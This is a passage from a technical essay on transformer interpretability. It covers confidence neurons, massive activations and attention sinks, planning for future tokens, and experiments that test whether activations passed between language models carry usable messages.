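$$W\,\frac{h + w}{s(h + w)} = \frac{Wh}{s(h + w)}$$

The matrix still ignores $w$, but $w$ has changed the number that divides everything else.

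For example, suppose the stream has three directions and there are two possible next tokens. The first two directions give the tokens' scores, and the matrix multiplies the third by zero. Suppose also that normalisation divides the stream by its length and multiplies it by 5. If $h$ is (4, 3, 0), its length is 5, so the scores are 4 and 3 and the first token gets a probability of 73%. Adding $w$ = (0, 0, 12) increases the length to 13, which shrinks the scores to 1.54 and 1.15. The first token is still more likely, but its probability falls to 60%.

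A vector in a reader's null space is therefore sure to have no effect on that reader only if the normalisation factor stays fixed. (The unread directions inside GPT-2 small's MLPs are not affected by this, because no normalisation comes between the neurons and $W_2$.)

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test while holding the normalisation factor at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For six of the suspected neurons, holding the factor fixed removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

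The strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is particularly active in repeated text, where the model can copy and becomes very confident. Stolfo and colleagues showed the model the same 100 tokens twice. When they capped the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average from the first showing, the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell by up to 70%. Forcing three induction heads to attend only to the first token brought the neuron's activation during the repeat close to its level in the first showing. This suggests that the heads send the neuron a signal that the model is copying, though the evidence is preliminary.

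Later work supports the view that confidence neurons act through normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the varying scaling factor in normalisation with a fixed one. This raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.10 on suitable text. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the three strongest confidence neurons increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. But ordinary fine-tuning weakened the neurons too, and Baroni and colleagues think that losing the neurons' effect explains only part of the overconfidence.

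These neurons don't explain why a model's confidence changes after the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same set, with similar weights, before and after that training. The neurons may also do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that they suppress copying from the context, and that ablating them changes what a model writes.

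Effects that pass through normalisation are easy to miss because a common shortcut holds the normalisation factor fixed when estimating a component's direct effect on the output. Baroni and colleagues found that, for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, this estimate was off by about half the size of the true effect on average. The attribution graphs described earlier also fix these factors, so they would show almost no connection between a confidence neuron and the output.

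A defender of the feature view could reply that the neuron represents "high confidence" or "this text is repeating". That is a reasonable description, since the neuron's activation rises in repeated text and ablating the neuron changes the output. It roughly meets Barez and colleagues' strict definition of a feature. "High confidence" also meets the broadest definition, which admits any function of the input, because it is a property of the model's prediction, which depends on the input.

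The reply works less well for the vector that the neuron writes. Later units read features through dot products, but the final matrix's dot products with this vector are close to zero. In the example, (0, 0, −12) would lower confidence as much as (0, 0, 12), because only the length matters. The vector is a message if a message only has to change what the final matrix receives, but not if a message needs a channel in Merullo and colleagues' sense, because no later weights read the subspace the vector occupies.

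### Very large activations that hardly vary

In Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B, a typical number in the residual stream is about 0.2 in size, but up to four numbers per text are in the hundreds or thousands. Sun, Chen and colleagues found these large values at two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). They appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

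The researchers changed these few activations once, in the layer where they first appear. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity / accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 / 68.95% | 4.88 / 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite / 36.75% | 5,729 / 37.50% |
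| Set to their average | 5.47 / 68.94% | 4.88 / 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm.

A number that never changes carries no Shannon information, because learning its value cannot reduce uncertainty. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B varies slightly, with a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, but the model works just as well when the activation is fixed at its mean, so the variation is apparently unnecessary. Removing the activation still harms the model because later weights were trained with it in place. It works like the constant $b$ in $Wx + b$, which does not depend on $x$ but is needed to get the right answer.

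Attention is the main thing that depends on this constant. Xiao and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that Xiao and colleagues used sinks in practice by keeping the sink tokens' keys and values in memory while a model processes a continuous stream of text.

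If the sink has a score of 4 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0, the sink gets 85% of the attention and the others share 15%. Lowering the sink's score to 0 raises the others' share to 91%. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head then writes about six times as much of the other tokens' content into the stream. The sink's high score therefore has a large effect on what the head writes, even though the sink token gives the head no information about the text.

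Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the constant reaches the heads. One or two early MLPs add the huge values to the residual stream, which carries them through the middle layers until late layers cancel them by adding their negatives. Normalisation divides the first token's vector by its very large length, which shrinks everything except the huge coordinates almost to zero. The result is nearly the same vector for any text, so each head gets a nearly constant key, and training can shape the head's queries to match or avoid it. The first token triggers this reliably because it can attend only to itself, so each layer's attention applies the same linear map to it in every text.

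Trained models depend on these values, but new models can do without them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which every head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. Massive activations did not develop, and the model performed as well as the standard one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time:

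| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Gate on each channel, set by the current activation | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate on each channel, fixed | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Trained only on predictions with long contexts | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The sink ratio measures how common sinks are. Extra normalisation greatly reduced the huge values but left the sinks, while training only on long contexts reduced the sinks and made the values larger. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) clamped the coordinates that hold the huge values in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models and found that their causal connection to sinks depends on the architecture. When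 Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2 models, the first token's vector was no longer unusually long, but the share of heads with a sink at that token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

The best clue to what sinks do comes from gates, which multiply a head's output by a number and so can turn the head down directly. Sinks nearly disappeared when that number depended on the current activation, but not when it was fixed. This suggests that heads use sinks to write less on some inputs than on others. The sink's key is a constant reference point. The query at the reading position varies, and it determines how much attention goes to the sink, so any information about the input is in the query.

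Some attention sinks send useful information instead of just discarding attention. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), which studies vision transformers, distinguishes sinks that contribute almost nothing from sinks that send the same useful update to many positions. Their attention patterns look the same, so one has to examine the value vectors to tell them apart. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) provides some evidence that sinks in language models also contain useful signals. Removing the sinks completely made performance worse, although moderately weakening them improved it.

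A massive activation can also reasonably be called a feature, because it carries information about where a text starts. It is nearly constant from text to text, but not from position to position. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in the vocabularies of seven models in first position, over 98% of the tokens produced a massive activation. The same tokens rarely did so in other positions, so "start of text" is a fairly accurate label. The start of a text can be decoded from the activation, and the heads' attention depends on the activation, so it passes the tests of information and use.

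But "start of text" describes the activation's trigger better than its function. In LLaMA2-7B, full stops and line breaks also trigger it, and in Mixtral, words such as "and" and "of" do as well. More importantly, the extra key in the modified GPT-2 had no position in the text and so could not represent its start, yet it made the massive activations unnecessary. The heads seem to need a fixed key, and the first token is a convenient place for one because every later position can attend to it.

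The early MLPs and the later heads share a channel in Merullo and colleagues' sense, but what passes through it isn't a message if a message must carry information that varies with the input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call massive activations "implicit parameters". This seems the best description, because the activations behave like part of the model's weights even though the model computes them afresh for every text.

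### Information for later tokens

A language model predicts the next token at every position, and later positions can attend to earlier ones. Researchers have found that the activations at one position also contain information about tokens further ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two explanations. In the "pre-caching" explanation, training makes the model compute something because it will help with later predictions, even though it doesn't help with the current one. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and this happens to be useful later as well.

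To tell these apart, they changed the training signal. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ the loss at position $j$. Ordinary training adds up the gradients

$$\sum_{i \le j} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $i < j$ adjust the computation at an earlier position to reduce a later loss. "Myopic" training leaves them out. A myopic model can still read earlier positions through attention, but training doesn't adjust the computation at those positions to make it useful later. If the myopic model performs as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough. If it performs worse, the gap measures the benefit of pre-caching.

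They first built a task that requires preparation. At each position $n$, a small transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The sine of $10x_n$ is never useful at position $n$, but it may be useful at any of the next ten positions. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer model, so it helps to compute one at each position and add them up later. The table shows the loss divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

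| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Probes found each position's sine in the ordinary models after the first layer, even at $p = 0.01$, where a given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed.

The gap was much smaller on real text. A model with GPT-2 small's architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got most of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that read the ordinary model's activations at earlier positions but was trained only on the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary model's current predictions only slightly worse.

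The gap grew with size among Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The comparison used models that had already had ordinary training and texts only 64 tokens long, so the experiment shows a trend but provides little evidence of how much preparation today's far larger models do.

The gap also depends on the data. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and got losses of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Probes for parts of speech and other syntax worked about equally well in both, so the myopic models' higher loss didn't come from a lack of simple grammar. In other small models, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that activations mostly carried information about the next few tokens when the task was to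 follow a grammar, but carried information about later tokens when the task was to find a path.

Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training develops because it helps at one position will also appear at others, even where it doesn't help. They tested this on a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so representing them doesn't help with the current prediction. Probes could still recover these squares, though less well than the others. The researchers traced the training updates and found that later predictions and the shared weights both contributed to representing these squares, while the current prediction made no detectable contribution.

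In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues also compared how much ablating each sparse autoencoder feature changed later predictions with how much it changed the next one. Features that mattered mostly for later predictions were less useful than others for decoding tokens up to five places ahead. They consider this strong evidence that the ability to decode future tokens comes from breadcrumbs. It doesn't rule out other kinds of preparation, since a model can store something useful for later, like the sines, without storing a future token.

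Decoding a future token isn't enough to show planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that a feature at an earlier position encode the future token and that removing the feature change whether that token appears. *LightMTP* (2026) trained models with an extra objective that makes future tokens easier to decode, and found that pushing this objective far enough made the models worse at predicting the next token.

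The sines in Wu and colleagues' task are both features and messages. Each sine is a function of the input that a probe can read. Later positions receive it through attention and depend on it for their answers. A list of features at position $n$ would include the sine but wouldn't explain why it is there, since nothing at that position uses it.

Breadcrumbs are features, and by the definition of use they are also messages, because later units read them and changing them changes later computation. Only a stricter definition, which requires a message to exist because of its effect on the units that read it, excludes them. Under that definition, whether an activation is a message depends on how training produced it, so two networks with identical weights could differ in whether their activations are messages. A feature that appears at a position only because of shared weights, and that no later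 unit reads there, is not a message under either definition, even though it carries information and may be easy to decode.

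## Activations sent from one model to another

It can be unclear whether an activation inside a single network counts as a message. In some systems of several language models, activations are messages by design, because engineers take them from one model and insert them into another instead of passing on text. Finding out whether the second model uses the information in them still requires an experiment.

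### How the systems work

A language model that writes text computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one, so a model that reads the text never sees the alternatives. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023) describes CIPHER, a method for debates between models that keeps them. At each step, the sender passes on an average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

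$$\bar{e} = \sum_t p_t\, e_t$$

If the sender assigns a 60% probability to "yes" and 40% to "no", the receiver gets a vector that reflects both. At the end of the debate, the method converts the vectors back into text by finding the nearest tokens.

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) took the vector from before the sender's last layers, because those layers discard facts that don't help to predict the next word. They paused the receiver partway through its layers, replaced its activation at the last token with the sender's, and let it continue. In one test, the sender read which landmark a person was at, and the receiver had to name the country. Sending this single vector raised performance from the level with no communication almost to that of one model given both prompts.

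Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, pass on much more. Their system, LatentMAS, uses the key-value cache, where a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The sender first takes a number of "latent" steps, in which it feeds its last-layer vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. The system then places the sender's entire cache, from every layer, in front of the receiver's. Both are copies of the same model with different instructions, such as to plan or to criticise, so the receiver's heads can attend to the sender's positions as if they were its own earlier tokens. If $v_j$ is the value stored for position $j$, a head in the receiver writes

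$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{sender}} A_{ij}\, W_O v_j \; + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{receiver}} A_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

The attention weights in the two sums together add up to one.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects different models through a small trained network. The network converts the sender's cache to suit the receiver and adds the result to the receiver's own cache, in whichever layers this helps. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such systems, covers 18 methods, which mostly send embeddings, hidden states or caches.

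The main argument for these systems is that activations can hold more information than text. Zou and colleagues prove that, assuming features are linear, expressing $m$ latent vectors of $d$ numbers in text without loss takes a number of tokens at least proportional to $dm/\log|V|$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. They put the advantage at up to 236 times for Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. They also report that LatentMAS scored 2.8% higher on average than the same chain of models exchanging text, and ran about four times as fast. Fu and colleagues report gains of 3.1 to 5.4 points over text.

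The theorem is about how much a message could contain, but accuracy can also improve for other reasons. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, the receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 41.5% on four sets of questions after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.4% with a cache from another copy of itself, and 48.0% with a cache from a different model. About three-quarters of the improvement over fine-tuning therefore didn't require a different model as the sender.

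### Signalling without listening

Researchers who train networks to develop their own signals met this problem earlier. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where a message depends statistically on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does. A message can therefore carry information that the receiver doesn't use.

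In an experiment by Lowe and colleagues, two small networks exchanged symbols and then each chose an action. Their rewards depended on a payoff table that both could see and that changed at random every round. One network learned to signal its next action clearly. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.202. The researchers then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. The mutual information between what a network sent and what it did was still 0.198, although none of its messages could reach the other network.

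The signals were a by-product of the design, because each network computed its message and action from the same hidden layer, which training organised by action. Even untrained message weights gave a value of 0.171, while separate networks for messages and actions gave only 0.028. Shared weights had a similar side effect in the Othello model, which represented squares that didn't help with its current prediction.

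The messages were of little use to the receivers, since a classifier could predict the other network's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message. When Lowe and colleagues changed the message in 1,000 test games of the smallest size, the receiver's choice of action barely changed in 89% of them.

They also warn against testing for communication by setting messages to zero. Networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so a receiver may fail when its message is set to zero even if the original message contained no useful information. Their own definition of positive listening has this weakness, because it compares how the receiver behaves when it gets the actual message with how it behaves when the message is zero. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds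 stricter versions.

### Four messages for the same problem

Zhang and Emu applied these ideas to LatentMAS in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (July 2026). They ran the receiver on each problem in four conditions: with the sender's message about that problem, with the sender's message about another problem of similar length, with a message the receiver had produced itself using the same amount of computation, and with no message. Everything else about the receiver stayed the same.

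| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Right message against none | The total effect of the channel |
| Other problem's message against none | The effect of getting any message of this kind |
| Right message against other problem's | The value of content about this problem |
| Right message against receiver's own | The value of having a separate sender |

The total effect is the sum of the effects in the second and third rows. The next table gives all three effects in percentage points of accuracy. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions.

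| Test and model | Problems × runs | Total effect | Any message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

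In the first row, the channel barely changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K because receiving a message lowered accuracy and the right content recovered most of the loss. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero. On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points, but more than half of that gain remained when the message was about a different problem.

Most of the other estimates are too uncertain to interpret separately. The interval for the value of the right content on MATH-500 runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points for Qwen3-4B and includes zero for Qwen3-8B. The intervals on ARC-Challenge also include zero. The apparent reversal between the two models on GSM8K is based on little data, since 2.29 points on 60 problems is a difference of fewer than two problems. The audit also can't show that any of these effects is negligible, because none of the intervals it plots for the right content or the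 separate sender lies entirely within one point of zero.

The comparison with the receiver's own message gave less consistent results. With the sender's message instead of its own, Qwen3-4B scored 2.00 points lower on GSM8K and 6.67 points higher on MATH-500, but both intervals include zero. Qwen3-8B scored 10.00 points higher on MATH-500 with the sender's message, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00, even though that message was about the wrong problem and its own was about the right one. The useful part may have been something common to all the sender's messages, such as its instructions, but with 40 problems and one run, the difference may also be chance.

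Zhang and Emu also measured how much each message changed the receiver's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Large changes on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge didn't reliably come with better accuracy, and some runs on MATH-500 gained accuracy with only small changes. A change in the receiver's predictions or a gain in its accuracy doesn't by itself show that the receiver used the content of the message.

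### When only the sender knows the answer

In August, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) published a larger audit, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, which separated problems the receiver could solve alone from those it could not.

For the second kind, they made up lists of four statements such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The sender read the list, and the receiver saw only a question asking which of the four names went with a given word. They then replaced the sender's cache with one from another example's list, one from a list that did not contain the answer, or one filled with zeros. Each figure below is the share of correct answers in 1,500 attempts with Qwen3-8B as the receiver.

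| System | Right cache | Other example's cache | Uninformative cache | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% | 2% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% | 21% | 6% |

With LatentMAS, the receiver clearly used the content. The most convincing evidence is that when it received another example's cache, about 64% of its answers were correct for that other example, compared with 21% to 23% when the cache was uninformative. As with replacing Texas with California, the substitute led to the answer it implied rather than just disrupting the original one.

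KVComm, which sends the cache from only some layers (11 of 36 in this test), transferred a little of the content. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer through Cache-to-Cache, although replacing its cache with zeros greatly reduced accuracy. Someone who ran only the zeroing test would have wrongly concluded that the cache carried the answer. The result may not apply to the tasks Fu and colleagues built Cache-to-Cache for, because they trained it with both models reading the same input. During training, it never had to convey facts that only the sender had.

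On ordinary problems, the right cache mattered much less. Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS on 500 problems from each benchmark, with five runs each. In all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, using the right cache instead of another problem's changed the score by reliably less than 2.8 points, a limit based on the gain Zou and colleagues had reported. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, a model from another developer, they found no benefit from the right cache, but the results varied too much to show that the difference was below 2.8 points.

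On the medical exam questions in MedQA, having a cache improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy substantially, but the cache's content made little difference. The model answered 64.2% correctly with no cache, 74.8% with another question's cache and 75.2% with the right one. Part of the 10.6-point gain from having any real cache came from better-formatted answers. Without a cache, the scoring program could not read an answer in 554 of 2,500 responses, compared with 34 with the right cache.

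With a cache of zeros, accuracy on MedQA was 60.5%, lower than with no cache at all. The attention formula may explain this. A key made of zeros gets a score of 0 but still receives some attention. If a head has one relevant token with a score of 4 and the cache adds 500 positions with scores of 0, those positions receive about 90% of the attention and contribute nothing. The effect depends on the model and task. Zeros did not noticeably harm the Qwen3 models on GSM8K, but Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy there was 79% with the right cache and 1% with zeros.

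The two audits agree more closely than their headline numbers suggest. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, Cheng and colleagues' figures imply that receiving any cache lowered the score by 3.12 points and that the right content raised it by 1.52. Zhang and Emu's estimates were larger but had the same signs, at −6.17 and +5.17. Cheng and colleagues' estimate for the right content is more precise, with an interval from 0.32 to 2.72 points that accounts for variation between problems as well as between runs.

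The two kinds of task differed in more than the information the receiver had, and those other differences might explain the results equally well. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the task with made-up lists but also gave the receiver the list as text. The receiver then answered every question correctly, whether it got the right cache or one from another example. This supports their explanation, though a receiver that already answers everything correctly cannot show any benefit from the right cache.

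A receiver may use the content it is sent without using the sender's reasoning. A LatentMAS cache includes the sender's prompt, so the list of names was in it before the sender took any latent steps. In a related system, *MaSRead* (2026) varied the number of these steps from 0 to 40. On three of its four kinds of task, accuracy hardly changed and was at least 93% with no steps, so the receiver was recovering the text the sender had encoded. On the fourth, the steps helped the system combine facts it could already retrieve.

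### Testing units inside one network

Cheng and colleagues point out that swapping messages between examples is the same basic idea as activation patching, which is useful inside one network for the same reason. An activation from another input is a normal activation, so if swapping it in changes the output, the change comes from what differs between the two inputs. Setting an activation to zero can do harm unrelated to what varies between inputs, as it did with the caches on MedQA and LLaMA2-7B's massive activations.

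The made-up lists show that the choice of replacement affects the size of the result. The receiver scored 89 points higher with the right cache than with another example's cache, and 76 points higher than with an uninformative one. The first difference is larger because the other example's cache gave the receiver false information. In the Mary and John circuit, patching in an activation from a sentence that repeats "Mary" likewise gives later heads a false signal. Wang and colleagues' averaged activations are closer to an uninformative message.

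A swap can also fail to remove the information if both questions have the same answer. On ARC-Challenge, 26% of the swapped caches came from questions with the same correct letter. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this on multiple-choice questions by swapping messages only between questions with different answers. Researchers who patch activations can choose their inputs in the same way.

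With two models, an experimenter can test the receiver on facts that only the sender has by leaving them out of the receiver's prompt. This test is harder to run inside a single network, where many components can read the same token and pass on what they find. A later head may not use one signal because it can get the same information elsewhere, much as the receivers on GSM8K could solve the problems themselves. The experimenter therefore has to find and block the other routes, and backup heads show how easy it is to miss one.

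Zhang and Emu's other two conditions have no clear equivalent within a single model. A separate language model can work without a message, but a later layer cannot run without the residual stream, so a "no message" condition always requires choosing a replacement for it. The receiver in LatentMAS can also produce its own message because it is a complete copy of the sender. An attention head is not a copy of the components it reads from and cannot produce their output.

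## Modules and message passing: where the comparison holds and where it fails

Engineers design multi-model systems so that the models exchange messages, but nobody designed the parts of a single transformer to do this. Even so, a transformer's equations closely match those of graph neural networks, where "message" is a technical term.

### The equations of message passing

A graph neural network works on a set of nodes joined by edges. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, used such networks to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and the bonds between them as edges. Each node $i$ has a state $h_i$. At every step, it receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up and updates its state:

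$$m_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} M(h_i, h_j, e_{ij}), \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = U(h_i, m_i)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours and $e_{ij}$ describes the edge, such as the type of bond. The network learns the message function $M$ and the update function $U$, which may differ from step to step. After the last step, a readout function $R$ turns the final states of all $n$ nodes into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = R(\{h_1, \ldots, h_n\})$$

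At least eight earlier models fit this form. In one, the update is $h_i + m_i$, which is also how a transformer component adds its output to the residual stream.

Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, maps attention onto the same equations. In the notation used earlier for a single head, the terms correspond as follows:

| Message passing | Attention |
|---|---|
| Node | Token position |
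| State of node $j$ | Residual stream $h_j$ |
| Neighbours of node $i$ | Every position that $i$ can attend to |
| Message from $j$ to $i$ | $A_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j$ |
| Combined message | Sum over all $j$ |
| Update | Add the sum to $h_i$, then apply the MLP |

In a language model, a position can attend to itself and to everything before it. The graph therefore has almost no structure of its own, and the attention weights play the role of bonds in a molecule. The readout fits less well because $R$ combines all the nodes without regard to order, whereas a language model makes a separate prediction at each position.

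The message itself doesn't quite fit either. Gilmer and colleagues' message function depends only on the two nodes and the edge between them. An attention weight depends on every position, because the normalising step divides by a total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

One can repair this by letting each position send both the vector $e^{s_{ij}} W_O W_V h_j$ and the number $e^{s_{ij}}$. The receiving position adds up the vectors and divides the total by the sum of the numbers. The equations then hold exactly, but the effect of each message still depends on all the others, which is how an attention sink can shrink everything else that a head writes.

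So token positions exchange messages in the technical sense. But the dispute over activations is mostly about heads and neurons, which in Joshi's graph help carry and process those messages and are not nodes themselves.

We can draw another graph with the components as nodes. If each earlier component $b$ has written a vector $o_b$ to the stream, and we hold normalisation fixed, a neuron with reading weights $r$ receives

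$$\sum_b r \cdot o_b$$

Each term is a message from one component, and the neuron's nonlinear function is the update. But this description fits every neural network by construction. An ordinary neuron sums $w_j a_j$ over the units before it, so each $w_j a_j$ would count as a message too. We therefore learn nothing about how a particular network is organised unless the comparison includes a claim that goes beyond the equations.

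### Networks built from modules

Some networks have modules and messages by design, and they show what more the comparison might claim. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) divide a recurrent network into several small ones, each with its own weights and its own state. One step works as follows:

1. Each module uses attention to read the current input, to which the designers have added a row of zeros.
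2. The modules that attend least to the zeros, and so most to the real input, become active. The number of active modules is fixed.
3. Each active module updates its own state with its own weights. Inactive modules keep their states unchanged.
4. Each active module reads from the states of all the modules through attention, and adds the result to its own state.

If $\tilde{h}_k$ is the state of module $k$ after its own update, $V_j$ is what module $j$ offers to the others and $A_{kj}$ is the attention weight between them, the last step gives

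$$h_k = \tilde{h}_k + \sum_j A_{kj} V_j$$

Goyal and colleagues wanted each module to keep working when others change. They compare this to two balls that move independently except when they collide. An ordinary recurrent network could in principle learn the same separation, but to keep $k$ processes fully separate, it would have to set a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of its recurrent weights to exactly zero, or 83% for six processes.

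*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021) replaces pairwise exchanges between modules with a common space. Specialist modules compete for the right to write to the space, and every specialist then receives its contents. A shared channel requires common representations, which the specialists develop by training together. The residual stream is also a common space, but every component writes to it on every input without competing.

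These networks suggest five conditions for a literal comparison with modules that exchange messages. Each message should have an identifiable sender and an intended receiver. Its content should be separable from everything else in transit, and its code should stay stable from one message to the next. Each module should also have a boundary.

### Activations as program memory

Olah prefers to compare a neural network to a compiled computer program. The network's weights correspond to the program's instructions, its activations to the contents of memory, and its features to variables. Someone reverse-engineering a program has to work out how to divide the memory into variables, and then what each variable stands for. An instruction such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless until you know what `x` and `y` are.

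Olah also explains why this research puts features before modules. A program written as one giant function is hard to understand, but one whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables would be far harder. If the features are right, each weight connects two of them, so researchers can examine each weight separately. Olah calls this the ultimate kind of modularity.

The memory comparison is closer to the communication view than it may seem, because Olah holds that a variable ultimately gets its meaning from how the program's operations use it. Which variables there are then depends on what reads them. But the comparison leaves out the idea of a message addressed to a particular recipient. Programmers already distinguish between two processes sending each other messages and one process writing to a shared location that the other reads later, which the first can do without specifying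 which process will read it.

### Senders and receivers in the residual stream

Suppose one head writes (2, 0) to the stream and another writes (1, 0). A reader with weights (1, 0) receives 3. It would also receive 3 if the first head had written (3, 0) and the second had written nothing. An experimenter who records each write can tell these cases apart, but the reader's output is the same in both, and so is the output of any later component that depends only on the reader. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) describe the same limitation across layers in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*. The output of layer 3 may still be present in the sum at layer 30, but layer 30 can't select it as layer 3's output.

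A signal in effect identifies its sender if only one component writes along the direction that the receiving component reads. This condition may not hold even in well-studied circuits. In the trace of the prompt about Jack and Kelly, four heads wrote the same signal at "Kelly", so the name mover received their sum.

Graph neural networks also sum messages, so summing is compatible with message passing in the technical sense. It conflicts only with the everyday idea that a message comes from a particular sender.

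The intended receiver is harder to find. A write doesn't specify which component should read it. Any later component can respond, and its own weights determine whether it does. The intended receiver could be defined as the component that training produced the write for, but this would exclude the later components that read "breadcrumbs". In most of the models in the communication map, at least half of all head pairs score above chance for keys. Many of these connections may be too weak to matter, but the pattern looks more like memory that many components can read than messages addressed to one receiver each.

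A write also stays in the stream after a component has read it. In Gilmer and colleagues' equations, a node's state is separate from the messages it receives. Attention between token positions preserves this separation, because $h_j$ remains at position $j$ while a head sends a transformed copy to position $i$. Between layers at the same position, a single vector is both the stored state and the message. An experimenter who deletes a write to block one message therefore also removes that write for every later reader, a problem that path patching avoids.

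### Content and code

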